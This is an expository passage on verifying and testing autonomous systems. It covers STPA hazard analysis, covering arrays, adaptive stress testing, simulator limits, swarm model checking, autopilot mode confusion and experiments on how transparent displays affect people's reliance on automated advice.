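Both methods are weak on their own because a car that never moves satisfies every condition above, and a car that ignores all pedestrians treats both coats alike. Testers therefore need separate requirements for completing the journey and for giving way. The relation may also be mistaken. An engineer who assumes that rain must always slow the car will get false alarms whenever the car is already moving slowly behind a lorry. Frequent failures that nobody can explain as faults suggest that the relation needs correcting.

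### Drafting specifications with language models

Writing such conditions for a whole vehicle takes a lot of skilled work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving part of this work to language models and similar systems. A model could extract requirements from ordinary documents, turn domain knowledge into precise conditions, and point out missing assumptions or contradictions.

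They would also have each component's specification state what the component assumes and what it provides. A pedestrian detector, for instance, should report each detection with the evidence for it, a measure of its uncertainty and the conditions under which the output is reliable. It should report "unknown" when those conditions do not hold.

Zheng and colleagues want engineers to treat the language model as an assistant, not an authority. Engineers would check that each draft has correct syntax and consistent types, and that some behaviour could satisfy all the requirements together. They would also trace each statement back to a system requirement and compare it with the system's observed behaviour. Checking whether the requirements can all be satisfied together would catch the two contradictory rules for the robot arm, provided the draft also stated that a tool is an object.

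These checks are better at finding malformed drafts than wrong ones. For example, a draft might tell a car to pass cyclists with a gap of 0.5 metres when the users need 1.5 metres. The statement is well formed, a car can satisfy it, and it may agree with recordings of a car that passes too closely. Tracing the number to its source would expose the mistake only if the source gives a number. The proposal is a research agenda, so it gives little evidence of how often models make such errors. It probably reduces the work of verification, but people who know what the system is for still have to do the validation.

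### Hazard analysis of a single command

Teams often write requirements one function at a time, which leaves out dangers that arise when functions interact. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding these dangers. It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which someone or something gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances, even if no part has broken. The Department of Defense recommends STPA for autonomous systems and refers testers to a 2018 handbook by Leveson and Thomas. The following example applies the method's four steps to a Level 3 car that can return control to its driver.

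1. The team defines the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is death or injury. One hazard is a moving car that nobody is controlling, and another is a car that the driver and the software are steering against each other.
2. The team draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. The software commands the steering and brakes, and it can return control to the driver. The driver can switch the software on and off. A display and a warning sound inform the driver, while a cabin camera and a sensor in the steering wheel inform the software about the driver.
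3. The team takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA offers four possibilities, shown in the table below.
4. The team works out how each unsafe command could come about.

| How "return control" can be unsafe | Example | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not give the command when it should | The car drives past the end of the mapped road and can no longer follow the lanes | Return control or stop safely before the mapped road ends |
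| The software gives the command when it should not | The driver is asleep | Keep control until the driver is demonstrably steering |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software releases the wheel and then sounds the warning | Complete the warning before releasing anything |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The software releases the steering but continues to brake | Release steering and brakes as one action |

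The last row matters only because returning control takes time. It would not apply to a command that takes effect in an instant.

In the fourth step, the team might ask why the software would return control to a sleeping driver. The camera may register sunglasses frames as open eyes, or the wheel sensor may register a knee as a hand. The designers may have assumed that anyone who presses a button is awake. The team also looks for cases where a correct command has the wrong result, such as when the software sounds a warning but the driver cannot hear it over loud music. All of these cases can occur without a broken component, and testers can try each one as a specific test.

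The method suits systems that combine people and software, and engineers can use it before they have built anything. It might have helped engineers foresee one of the problems in the eight-car test by Gunter and colleagues, where cruise control switched itself off during the heaviest braking in the line. A team that asks when it is unsafe to return control to the driver will soon think of hard braking ahead. However, the team would have needed the stability formula or the road test to learn that a gentle slowdown at the front can become hard braking at the back.

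The guidebook warns that results vary widely with the expertise of the people involved, and that STPA does not itself estimate how probable or severe a hazard is. A team may therefore end up with hundreds of scenarios and no basis for deciding which to test first. The analysis has failed if an incident involves a command, a controller or a source of information that is missing from the diagram. Two teams can find such gaps earlier by working separately and comparing their lists, since a large difference means at least one list is incomplete.

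### How many combinations a test plan can cover

Suppose the analysis finds 12 factors that matter, such as weather, lighting, road surface and the driver's posture, and each can take four values. There are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, combinations. Simulating each one for a minute would take one computer about 32 years.

Testers need far fewer tests if most failures depend on only a few factors at once. Each test sets all 12 factors, so it covers 66 of the 1,056 possible pairs of values. Any two factors have 16 combinations, and a test can include only one of them, so covering every pair takes at least 16 tests. By the same reasoning, covering every group of three values takes at least 64.

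These minimums cannot be achieved with 12 factors, because 16 tests can cover all pairs for at most five factors with four values each, and 64 can cover all triples for at most six. Covering all triples for 12 factors needs at most 607 tests. A random test has a 1 in 64 chance of including any particular triple of values, so 607 random tests would miss an average of 0.99 of the 14,080 triples. Because this average is below one, at least one set of 607 tests must miss none.

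| What the tests must cover (12 factors, 4 values) | Combinations to cover | Lower limit on tests | Tests that are certainly enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 1,056 | 16 | 108 |
| Every triple | 14,080 | 64 | 607 |
| Every group of four | 126,720 | 256 | 3,003 |
| Everything | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |

Even the 607 tests take only about ten hours at a minute each. A covering array is a set of tests that covers every combination of a given size, and good algorithms find smaller arrays than random choice does.

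The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes many ready-made arrays. Its *Table for CA(4,k,6)* gives sizes for a harder problem, covering every combination of values for any four factors when each factor has six values. For 12 factors, the array has 4,295 tests, compared with a lower limit of 1,296 and about 2.2 billion possible combinations. Running it would take three days at a minute per test. For 30 factors, the array has only 7,473 tests, although there are about 2 × 10²³ possible combinations. NIST notes that the optimal sizes are mostly unknown, so published arrays may not be the smallest possible.

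The case for such designs rests on studies of past software failures. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a web server in which a single value triggered about 40% of failures and a pair of values triggered another 30%. Combinations of three or fewer values accounted for almost 90%. Across the applications studied, no fault had yet required a combination of seven values to trigger it.

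This is encouraging, but a web server is much simpler than a driverless car in traffic. The counts also include only failures that somebody found and explained, and failures that depend on many factors are the hardest to find. Some evidence comes from work on autonomy. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues describe a project that combined this kind of design with random sampling to test software that diagnoses faults in a larger system. The tests revealed possible weaknesses and showed that the software was too sensitive to some of its settings.

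A design that covers all triples does not guarantee coverage of larger combinations. A set of 607 random tests would miss a particular combination of four values about 9% of the time, one of five about 55% and one of six about 86%. It is a warning sign if a second array of the same strength finds failures the first one missed, because those failures must depend on more factors than the design covers or on something outside the list.

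Covering arrays also leave out the order of events unless the tester includes it. In the Tesla recall, a car could brake falsely after waking from a parked mode, so a list of current conditions would have missed the cause. The tester could add the previous mode as a thirteenth factor, but there are far too many possible histories to include them all. Failures can also occur between the tested values, for instance at a sun angle of 7 degrees when the plan tests 5 and 10.

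### Searching for likely failures

A program can use the result of each simulated run to choose the next test, rather than following a list fixed in advance. The guidebook describes tools that use this method to look for boundaries, where a system's output changes rapidly, and then concentrate further tests there. This would help with the sun angle, provided the simulation represents the real system well enough.

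Adaptive stress testing searches for sequences of events that end in failure, and it needs no access to the internal workings of the system being tested. Lee and colleagues introduced it to test a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions, according to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

At each moment of a simulated run, a second program, called the adversary, chooses a disturbance such as sensor noise, a gust of wind or a movement by another vehicle. The system under test responds, and the simulator calculates what happens next and reports whether a failure has occurred. The adversary learns by reinforcement learning, adjusting its choices over many runs to earn a higher score.

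The score determines what kind of failure it finds. If the adversary earned points for any crash, it would learn to use absurd disturbances, such as a hurricane on a calm day. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely failure. If *x*ₜ is the disturbance at time *t* and *p*(*x*ₜ) its probability, the aim is to maximise

log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂) + … + log *p*(*x*ₙ)

over the sequences that end in failure. The sum of the logarithms is highest when the probability of the whole sequence is highest, and it lets the program give part of the score after every step. In the usual form of the method, a run that ends without a failure incurs a large penalty. The penalty is smaller if the run came close, so the adversary can tell when it is getting warmer.

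For example, suppose a car measures the position of a pedestrian five times, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. In simulation, the car hits the pedestrian if one measurement is wrong by 1 metre, or if all five are wrong by 0.4 metres in the same direction. An error of *k* standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood by *k*²/2 compared with no error. The single error of 5 standard deviations therefore lowers it by 12.5, and the five errors of 2 standard deviations lower it by 2 each, or 10 in total. This makes the five smaller errors about 12 times as likely (e^2.5) as the single large one. A tester who tries only large single errors would miss the more likely cause of the collision.

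Researchers have since applied the method to driving, autonomous ferries and planning by language models, according to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026). They have also moved from finding any failure towards finding varied ones, because a search that has found one failure tends to keep finding similar ones, from which an engineer learns little more than from the first.

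*Dynasto* (2026), a study of automated driving, deals with both implausible and repetitive failures. It trains an adversary to provoke collisions in a simulator and also searches over the starting positions and speeds, which can determine whether a failure is reachable. It discards any collision that the adversary causes by driving unrealistically close or making a physically implausible manoeuvre. The researchers found roughly 200 different valid failures for each driving system they tested. Software grouped the failures into about 12 patterns by how the vehicles had interacted, and the researchers examined the patterns by hand for systematic weaknesses.

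Unlike the original form of adaptive stress testing, Dynasto checks failures for plausibility instead of ranking them by probability. The 12 patterns may be its most useful result, since a team can investigate 12 problems but not 200. Neither number measures how often a car would crash on the road, because the adversary was designed to make it crash.

The main advantage of guided search is that it finds rare failures efficiently. If a failure occurs in one of every ten million ordinary runs, random testing needs about ten million runs to find it once. The main danger is reading too much into a search that finds nothing. The system may be safe, but the adversary may also have learned badly, or its list of disturbances may omit one that would cause a failure. Testers can check the search by planting a known fault in the system and seeing whether the adversary finds it. Which route to failure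 counts as most likely also depends entirely on the assumed probabilities. In the example above, a dirty lens would shift all five measurements together, making the five-error route far more common than calculated.

### When the simulator is wrong

Search takes a simulator to extreme conditions, where its makers usually had the least data to check it against. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a simulator can be accurate on average and wrong about extremes. In its example of seven network delays from a real system and seven from a simulation, the middle values are close, at 14 and 15, but the longest real delay is 50 and the longest simulated one is 32. If a vehicle loses control when a delay reaches 40, the simulator will never show it. The simulation by Gunter and colleagues similarly made the last car's slowdown much too mild.

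*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) compared a group of robots in a simple simulator, a more detailed simulator and the real world. The researchers marked an amber zone and a red zone around a fire exit and measured how often a robot entered them. The probabilities of entry changed between the two simulators and again with real robots. The researchers had expected this, partly because the control software handled random movement, collision avoidance and location differently across the versions.

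All three settings revealed violations of the requirements. The simple simulator also showed that the robots avoided each other more often than they did their main tasks, which could leave the whole group busy without making progress. So even a crude simulator can expose a faulty design, but engineers should not assume that its probabilities hold for the real machine.

Testers usually check the worst simulated failures by repeating them on a test track or on real hardware. If a failure disappears, the simulator may have exaggerated it, or the physical test may not have reproduced the conditions. This catches false alarms, but not real failures that the simulator cannot produce. To look for those, testers have to take incidents and near misses from real operation and try to recreate them in simulation. If they cannot recreate an incident, the simulator is probably missing something, and they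 should review every earlier search that relied on it.

### Proving a property for every swarm above a certain size

Some claims about groups of machines cannot be proved by any number of simulations. A robot swarm, for example, is a group of simple, identical robots that follow local rules, and its size may change as robots break down or join. A formation that ten flying robots can hold may fail with eleven, so simulating every size up to 50 does not show for certain how 51 robots will behave.

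Model checking automatically and exhaustively searches a simplified model for states that break a stated rule, which offers certainty for a swarm of fixed size. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, extended it to swarms of any size and tried it on the alpha algorithm, a set of rules meant to keep robots together. A robot moves forward while enough others are within radio range. If too few are in range, it turns round, and once enough are back in range, it makes a random 90-degree turn and continues. They required every robot to know that, however long the swarm runs, it will always be reconnected eventually.

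Their method keeps one robot in full detail and replaces the others with a list of the states that at least one of them is in. The list does not record how many robots are in each state, so it stays finite however large the swarm becomes. If the requirement holds in this simplified model, it holds for every swarm, but a failure is inconclusive because the model may allow behaviour that no real swarm could produce.

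In that case, the software looks for a cutoff, a number of robots beyond which adding more cannot change the answer. For the alpha algorithm, the cutoff was three. The requirement failed with three robots, so it fails for every larger swarm.

The failure begins with all three robots on the same square of a five-by-five grid whose edges wrap round. Their radios have a range of one square. Two robots go east and one goes west, which puts them two squares apart and out of range. The lone robot turns round and follows the pair, but all the robots move at the same speed, so it stays two squares behind forever.

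Finding the cutoff took about nine minutes, and checking three robots took 15 seconds. By comparison, a direct check of five robots involved 2.76 × 10³⁴ states, and a check of seven timed out.

Other group behaviour appears only when the group is large enough. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015), Kouvaros and Lomuscio define such behaviour as emergent if there is a threshold size at and above which every swarm shows it. Their procedure for finding a threshold has three stages:

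- It builds a simplified model like the one above.
- It removes sequences that only repeat the same cycle more often than the requirement could distinguish.
- It counts how many robots are necessary to produce every sequence that remains.

The requirement either holds for all swarms of at least that size or fails for all of them, so checking one is enough. The threshold need not be the smallest possible, and the result does not apply to swarms below it.

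They applied this to the beta algorithm, another set of rules for gathering robots, on the same size of grid. The requirement was that every robot should know that all of them will eventually be permanently connected. The calculation gave a threshold of 16 robots, and the requirement fails at that size, so no swarm of 16 or more is guaranteed to settle into a stable cluster.

Unlike simulation, the procedure always reaches an answer that covers an unlimited number of swarms, but the computation it needs is a serious obstacle. The last step requires checking a swarm at the threshold, and in the other study a direct check ran out of time at seven robots. One counterexample is enough to show that a requirement fails, but proving that it holds would mean searching all the states of a 16-robot swarm. Kouvaros and Lomuscio had not yet implemented the procedure in software when they published it.

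The proofs also depend on the strong assumptions that the robots are identical, have a finite number of states, and all move at the same time on a finite grid that wraps round. The model of the alpha algorithm leaves out collision avoidance. Some of these assumptions are necessary because the general problem has no solution. Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) showed in *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* that no program can settle every safety question about robots on a ring of any size if the robots move at independent times, but that a program can if they all move at the same time.

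Real robots do not keep exactly the same speed, so the lone robot in the alpha example might eventually catch up with the others, and the proof may overstate the problem. A proof that a requirement holds could also rest on a false assumption, in which case a real swarm might do something the proof rules out. Engineers would then have to find out which assumption was false, so it makes sense to test each one on the real machines before relying on the proof.

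Faulty robots violate the assumption that all members of a swarm are identical. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) reports that Kouvaros and Lomuscio later added deliberate faults to the alpha model and calculated the ratio of faulty to working robots at which the swarm stops meeting its requirements. It also reports Winfield and Nembrini's finding that a robot that fails partially causes more trouble than one that fails completely. Tests that only involve switching robots off would therefore miss the more harmful case.

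## Checking whether the operator can know what the machine will do

Engineers can also use model checking to compare a machine with what its operator believes about it. A machine can meet every requirement its testers wrote and still be hard to supervise, because an operator who expects it to do something else may press the wrong button or fail to press one when needed.

### Mental models and mode confusion

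A mental model only has to be good enough to operate the machine, so it leaves out most of the detail. A driver may know that cruise control holds a set speed and that lifting a foot off the accelerator slows the car. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013), a review of the field, describes a simple model of a car in which a model checker found that these two behaviours could together lead a driver to run a red light. The driver switches on cruise control, accelerates to get ahead of a merging car and stays at the higher speed. On seeing a red light, the driver lifts off the accelerator, but the car slows only to the cruising speed and continues through the light.

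This is an automation surprise, in which a system behaves differently from what its operator's mental model predicts. A common cause is mode confusion, in which the operator believes the system is in one mode when it is in another. The same action can have different results in different modes, so a driver who has forgotten that cruise control is on will misjudge what lifting off the accelerator does. Bolton and his co-authors trace mode confusion to displays that give too little feedback and to operators who misunderstand how the automation works.

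The usual way to look for such problems is to watch real operators in a simulator, but these experiments can cover only a few of the possible sequences of events. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, proposed writing down the operator's mental model as a second, simpler machine. A computer then runs both machines through every possible sequence and reports any point where their behaviour differs.

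### An autopilot that climbed through its altitude

Rushby took his example from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. The study recorded five cases in which an aircraft departed from its assigned altitude. To follow this one, it is enough to know four of the autopilot's "pitch modes", which determine how the aircraft climbs or levels off:

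- In vertical speed mode, the aircraft climbs at a rate the pilot sets.
- In airspeed mode, it climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed the pilot has set.
- In altitude capture mode, it levels off smoothly as it approaches the chosen altitude.
- In altitude hold mode, it stays at its current altitude.

The pilot can also arm a capture, which makes the autopilot stop climbing at a chosen altitude. Otherwise, an aircraft climbing in vertical speed or airspeed mode keeps climbing indefinitely. When the aircraft nears the chosen altitude with the capture armed, the autopilot automatically enters altitude capture mode and disarms the capture, since the levelling-off has begun.

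The crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set the new altitude, which armed the capture, and chose a climb rate of about 2,000 feet per minute. At 4,000 feet he switched to airspeed mode. Three seconds later, the autopilot entered altitude capture mode and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back in vertical speed mode with no altitude to stop at. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, in airspace that controllers might have assigned to another aircraft.

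Contrary to the captain's explanation, the capture had armed correctly, and his own adjustment had cancelled it. The only warning was a small window on the display that changed from "ALT" to blank, and nobody can read and act on a change in a tenth of a second.

#### The model and the rule

Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables, the pitch mode and a flag for whether altitude capture is armed. He left out speed, climb rate and the altitude itself, and kept only the events "near the altitude" and "arrived at the altitude".

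He assumed the pilot held two plausible beliefs. One is that the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, while the capture controls whether the climb has a limit. The other is that a capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. A single flag can represent both beliefs. It switches on when the pilot arms the capture and off when the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot presses the button again. Nearing the altitude does not change the flag, because this pilot does not consider altitude capture mode.

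Four pitch modes and two flags give at most 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The rule that should always hold is:

pilot's flag is on ⇔ (capture is armed, or pitch mode is altitude capture)

In other words, the pilot expects the aircraft to level off exactly when the autopilot is set to level it off. Eight of the 16 combinations satisfy the rule and eight break it, so the question is whether any sequence of events leads to one of the bad eight. Rushby's search program, Murφ, found one in 0.24 seconds:

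| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects a limit? | Rule holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot arms the capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft comes near the altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

This is the sequence from the simulator. The third row is the dangerous one, although the rule still holds there. The pilot's expectation is correct only because of a mode missing from the pilot's model, and an action that was harmless a moment earlier now removes the limit.

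The model also allows physically impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude without first coming near it. Rushby left these in on purpose. As with the simplified swarm models, an engineer can rely on a clean result, but a failure may be a false alarm, which the engineer can remove by adding detail to the model.

#### What each repair did

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found this problem by examining a written specification of the autopilot by hand. They looked for design features that tend to confuse operators, such as mode changes without any action by the pilot. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft enters altitude hold mode. Rushby added this change to his model and reran the search, then kept changing the design until the search found no more problems.

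| Design | Sequence that breaks the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Arm the capture, come near, select vertical speed | The pilot expects a limit, but the aircraft has none |
| Capture stays armed until altitude hold | Arm the capture, select altitude hold on the way up | The autopilot disarms the capture, but the pilot thinks it is still armed |
| As above, but selecting altitude hold only suspends the capture | Arm the capture, come near, press the capture button again | The pilot thinks the capture is off, but the aircraft is still levelling off |
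| As above, and the autopilot ignores the capture button in altitude capture mode | None | Murφ reports no error |

The first repair removed the original surprise but introduced a new one. Leveson and Palmer had not reported the new surprise, though they had warned that their change might conflict with other goals of the design. Even in a machine with two variables, a local correction can easily cause trouble elsewhere. Each search took no more than a quarter of a second, so it is practical to repeat the whole check after every change.

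The final design has only seven reachable combinations. Three pitch modes can each occur with the capture on or off, and altitude capture mode can occur only with it on. In all seven, the pilot's flag matches the autopilot's.

The last repair assumes that the pilot knows when a button press has had no effect, because the model leaves the pilot's flag unchanged when the autopilot ignores the button. A pilot who believes the button has worked would be confused again. Rushby acknowledged that the best solution was not obvious and chose this one for simplicity.

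He also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that could flip the pilot's flag at any moment. The search then found many errors, as expected. He next added a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. He also relaxed the rule so that pilot and autopilot had to agree only after each of the pilot's actions, which is when a wrong belief would lead to a wrong prediction. With these changes the errors disappeared. The light would not have helped the captain under the original logic, because it would have gone out a tenth of a second before he turned the wheel. It works here because the repaired autopilot keeps the capture armed while levelling off.

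### Deciding what the display must show

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann included the display from the start, whereas Rushby added it at the end as a remedy. Their method combines models of the machine, the interface and the user, and steps them through the possible events together. It checks for error states, in which the user model and the machine are in different modes, and for blocked transitions, in which an action would change the machine's mode but the user model contains no such change. According to Bolton and colleagues, Degani, Heymann and their co-workers applied the method to an autopilot, a cruise control and an automatic landing system.

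A delivery robot might have four internal states: driving, giving way to someone, held at a gate, and held at a kerb. After giving way, it sets off again by itself once the path is clear, but when held, it sets off only if an operator presses "Go". Its display has two labels, "Moving" and "Stopped".

Suppose an operator believes that a stopped robot always waits for "Go". If the robot gives way to a pedestrian and drives off once the path clears, she still thinks it is standing still, which is an error state. An operator who believes that a stopped robot always sets off by itself has a different problem. When the robot stops at a gate, he doesn't know that pressing "Go" would start it, so it keeps waiting there in what is called a blocked transition.

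Training the operator cannot solve this, because "Stopped" covers two situations in which the same event has different results. The display needs a third label, such as "Waiting for you", but not a fourth, because a robot held at a gate and one held at a kerb respond to every event in the same way.

Heymann and Degani turned this reasoning into a procedure for designing displays. The analyst starts with the full model of the machine and decides which groups of states the operator must be able to tell apart. The procedure then merges states within each group wherever this creates no inconsistency. The result is a small model that is still safe to operate by, and it specifies what the display must convey and what training must teach. Rushby suggests that if even the simplest adequate mental model needs many states, the system may be too complex for people to operate reliably.

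Simpler checks use only a model of the interface. One study in Bolton and colleagues' review examined a pump that delivers medicine into a patient's vein. Three messages on the top line of its screen meant that the pump was running, and the researchers checked whether one of them always appeared while the pump ran and never appeared at other times. The check failed because pressing a function key could replace the message while medicine was still flowing.

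Another approach models what operators know about reaching their goals, but not how they think the machine works. Jan Bredereke applied it to telephone services, including the call-waiting feature discussed earlier. A caller learns that she can put anyone on hold. She puts one person on hold to ring the emergency services, then wants to put the emergency operator on hold to pass on the advice. Some telephones do not allow this for emergency numbers, so she cannot get back to the person who needs help. Each feature behaves as designed. The model checker found the conflict by searching for a goal that the caller should be able to reach but could not.

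### How far to rely on such a check

Bolton and colleagues stress state explosion more than any other limit. Adding 20 independent on-off settings to Rushby's 16 combinations would give about 17 million, which was manageable even in 2002. Adding 40 would give about 18 trillion. The number of rules can also grow quickly. To show that a user could get from any screen of a medical syringe pump to any other, researchers had to check every pairing of 54 interface states, which is nearly 3,000 rules if each direction counts separately.

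Quantities that vary continuously, such as speed, are harder to handle. At the time of the review, the available methods could deal with about half a dozen of them. Abstraction helps. Rushby, for example, replaced altitude with "near" and "arrived". He and others later used newer techniques to detect a known problem in the speed protection of an older Airbus A320. *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, by Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, describes work that grew out of applying such a comparison to a realistic autopilot model. The method has therefore been used on more than toy examples, though mostly on parts of a system.

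The validity of the human model is a harder problem, because faster computers will not solve it and an operator's mental model cannot be observed directly. The psychologist Donald Norman, whom Bolton and colleagues cite, noted that real mental models are incomplete, unstable and vague at the edges, and that people have difficulty using them to make predictions. A flag that is either on or off captures none of this. Researchers have used questionnaires and training materials to build more realistic models. Denis Javaux started with a model of complete knowledge of a system and let the parts that operators seldom use fade, which produced mode confusion in an autopilot under rare conditions. His approach is probably closer to how pilots make mistakes.

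Rushby replies that his method performs "refutation rather than verification". It looks for faults and does not try to prove that there are none, so it does not need an exact model of anyone's mind. It only needs an expectation that a reasonable operator might hold, such as one taken from the manual. If the machine violates that expectation, the method gives engineers a specific sequence of events to try in a simulator, where they can find out within minutes whether it misleads real pilots.

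The reply is convincing when the search finds an error. It also implies that "no error found" means little, though readers of a test report may easily think it means more. A clean result covers only one assumed set of beliefs and one simplified model of the machine, and Rushby stated that he had no idea whether his model matched the real autopilot. The method also does not cover an operator who is too busy to look at the display or who recalls the wrong mental model under stress. Bolton and colleagues found little or no work on deriving workload, timing or trust from such checks, and recommend using the checks alongside simulation and experiments with people.

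### Showing the machine's plan, reasons and confidence

A good mode display shows operators which rules the machine is following. Many autonomous systems also choose among options within a single mode, so designers have tried showing the machine's plan, the reasons for it and the predicted results. Researchers call this transparency. It is meant to produce calibrated trust, which means people trust the machine as much as its reliability in a given situation warrants.

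A questionnaire can measure trust, but *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) treats reliance separately, as behaviour. To measure reliance, testers need to know both how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. An operator who accepts everything scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second.

A group at the University of Western Australia has run a series of such experiments. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 students to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. A software aid recommended one and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display showed only how the aid weighed the three criteria. In the other half, it also showed the aid's calculations,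 including which conditions the aid had taken into account, such as rain. If the aid overlooked rain, an attentive student could see that the rain symbol was missing.

For students who received no information about the aid's confidence, the results were:

| Measure | Criteria only | Criteria and calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
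| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, rated from 1 to 10 | 4.56 | 4.31 |
| Trust, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.29 | 2.58 |

Overall accuracy rose from about 82% to 86.5%. Nearly all the gain came from students accepting more of the correct advice. In 100 missions, the aid gave wrong advice 25 times, and the students followed it about seven of those times whether or not they could see the calculations. The same students had chosen correctly in 84% of their practice missions, without any aid. The comparison is rough because the practice missions came first and there were only 20 of them, but it suggests that advice without reasons added little.

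The unchanged rejection rate is the most important result for anyone who relies on an operator to catch unforeseen behaviour. The operator has to notice the rare case in which the machine is wrong, and the display made people quicker and more trusting but no better at noticing such cases. A tester who measured only overall accuracy would still record an improvement.

#### Does the result hold elsewhere?

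*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pools six of the group's experiments with this kind of task and finds the same pattern. On average, more transparent displays led people to accept more correct advice, decide faster, report less workload and trust the aid more. But the displays did not lead people to reject more wrong advice, and they made people more inclined to agree with the aid.

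Six experiments by one laboratory on one task are a narrow basis for a general claim. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. The two results are compatible if the benefit depends on the task.

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) reports a US Army experiment in which 24 Army aviators handled several simulated cockpit tasks at once. Software took over some of the work when it estimated that they were overloaded. Displays that showed the automation's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload. The aviators understood the situation and predicted what would happen next better with plainer displays. The extra information alone did not significantly raise trust, which depended more on whether the aviators could choose when the automation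 took over.

The most likely explanation is that reading a display takes attention. A student with one decision to make and up to 25 seconds for it has time to study a bar chart, whereas an aviator with four tasks running has to take that time from one of them. The aviators, unlike the students, were also professionals, so the experiments do not isolate the cause. Whatever the cause, testers should try a display under the workload of the real job, because a result from a quiet laboratory may reverse there.

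Vogl and colleagues recommend plain displays by default, with explanations at selected moments or on request. However, people often do not ask for explanations. In two further experiments, with 73 and 88 students, Tatasciore and colleagues let people choose the more detailed display for each mission. They chose it only 39% and 43% of the time, although doing so carried no penalty, and about a fifth never chose it. Having the choice did not improve their accuracy. They tended to ask for detail on missions that looked difficult, but a machine can also be wrong when the situation looks easy.

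#### Showing how sure the machine is

In the 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues found no overall benefit from showing people how confident the aid was, although this seems a sensible way to tell people when to check if they cannot check everything. About half the students saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and they knew that these meant 90% and 60%. The figures were accurate, which cannot be guaranteed for most real systems.

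The confidence label changed how willing the students were to agree with the aid, but their ability to tell good advice from bad stayed about the same. When the label showed only moderate confidence, they rejected 74% of the aid's wrong advice, compared with 64% when it showed high confidence. But they also accepted less of its correct advice, 87% compared with 91%.

These rates imply that the students chose correctly in about 88% of the highly confident missions. They would have scored 90% if they had always accepted the aid's choice. This fits a common finding, reported in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, that when an AI system is clearly better than the people it advises, the two together usually do worse than the system alone. In the somewhat confident missions, the students scored about 82%, far above the aid's 60%.

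Tatasciore and her co-authors review an earlier study in which a system advised pilots about ice on the aircraft and reported its confidence in that advice. Pilots who received this information were less likely to follow the system blindly, but many always disagreed with it when its confidence was low, so they rejected correct advice.

#### Making people check

Explanations can increase misplaced trust. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experiments in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content. In a study of brain imaging, fluent explanations from a language model had this effect and led people to defer to wrong recommendations.

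Telling people to be careful does not seem to help much either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the software detected when a participant's trust was inappropriate and told them to take their time and check the display, but their accuracy did not improve. A more specific prompt may work better. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), written and visual explanations made no significant difference to people using AI advice, but when the AI system asked them questions, they became significantly more likely to follow correct advice and less likely to follow wrong advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites related evidence that explanations help most when they show where and why the system might fail.

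A question makes the operator think about the decision before accepting it, which takes time. The delay may be acceptable for a planner choosing a vehicle, but a question is useless to a driver who has two seconds to respond to a takeover request, the signal to resume control.

### Systems with no short list of modes

Rushby's method needs a machine whose behaviour fits into a small number of modes. A car that steers with a neural network may show only two modes on its dashboard, on and off, and nearly everything its driver needs to predict happens in the "on" mode. The engineers cannot list every situation in which the car will brake, because the network learned when to brake from data.

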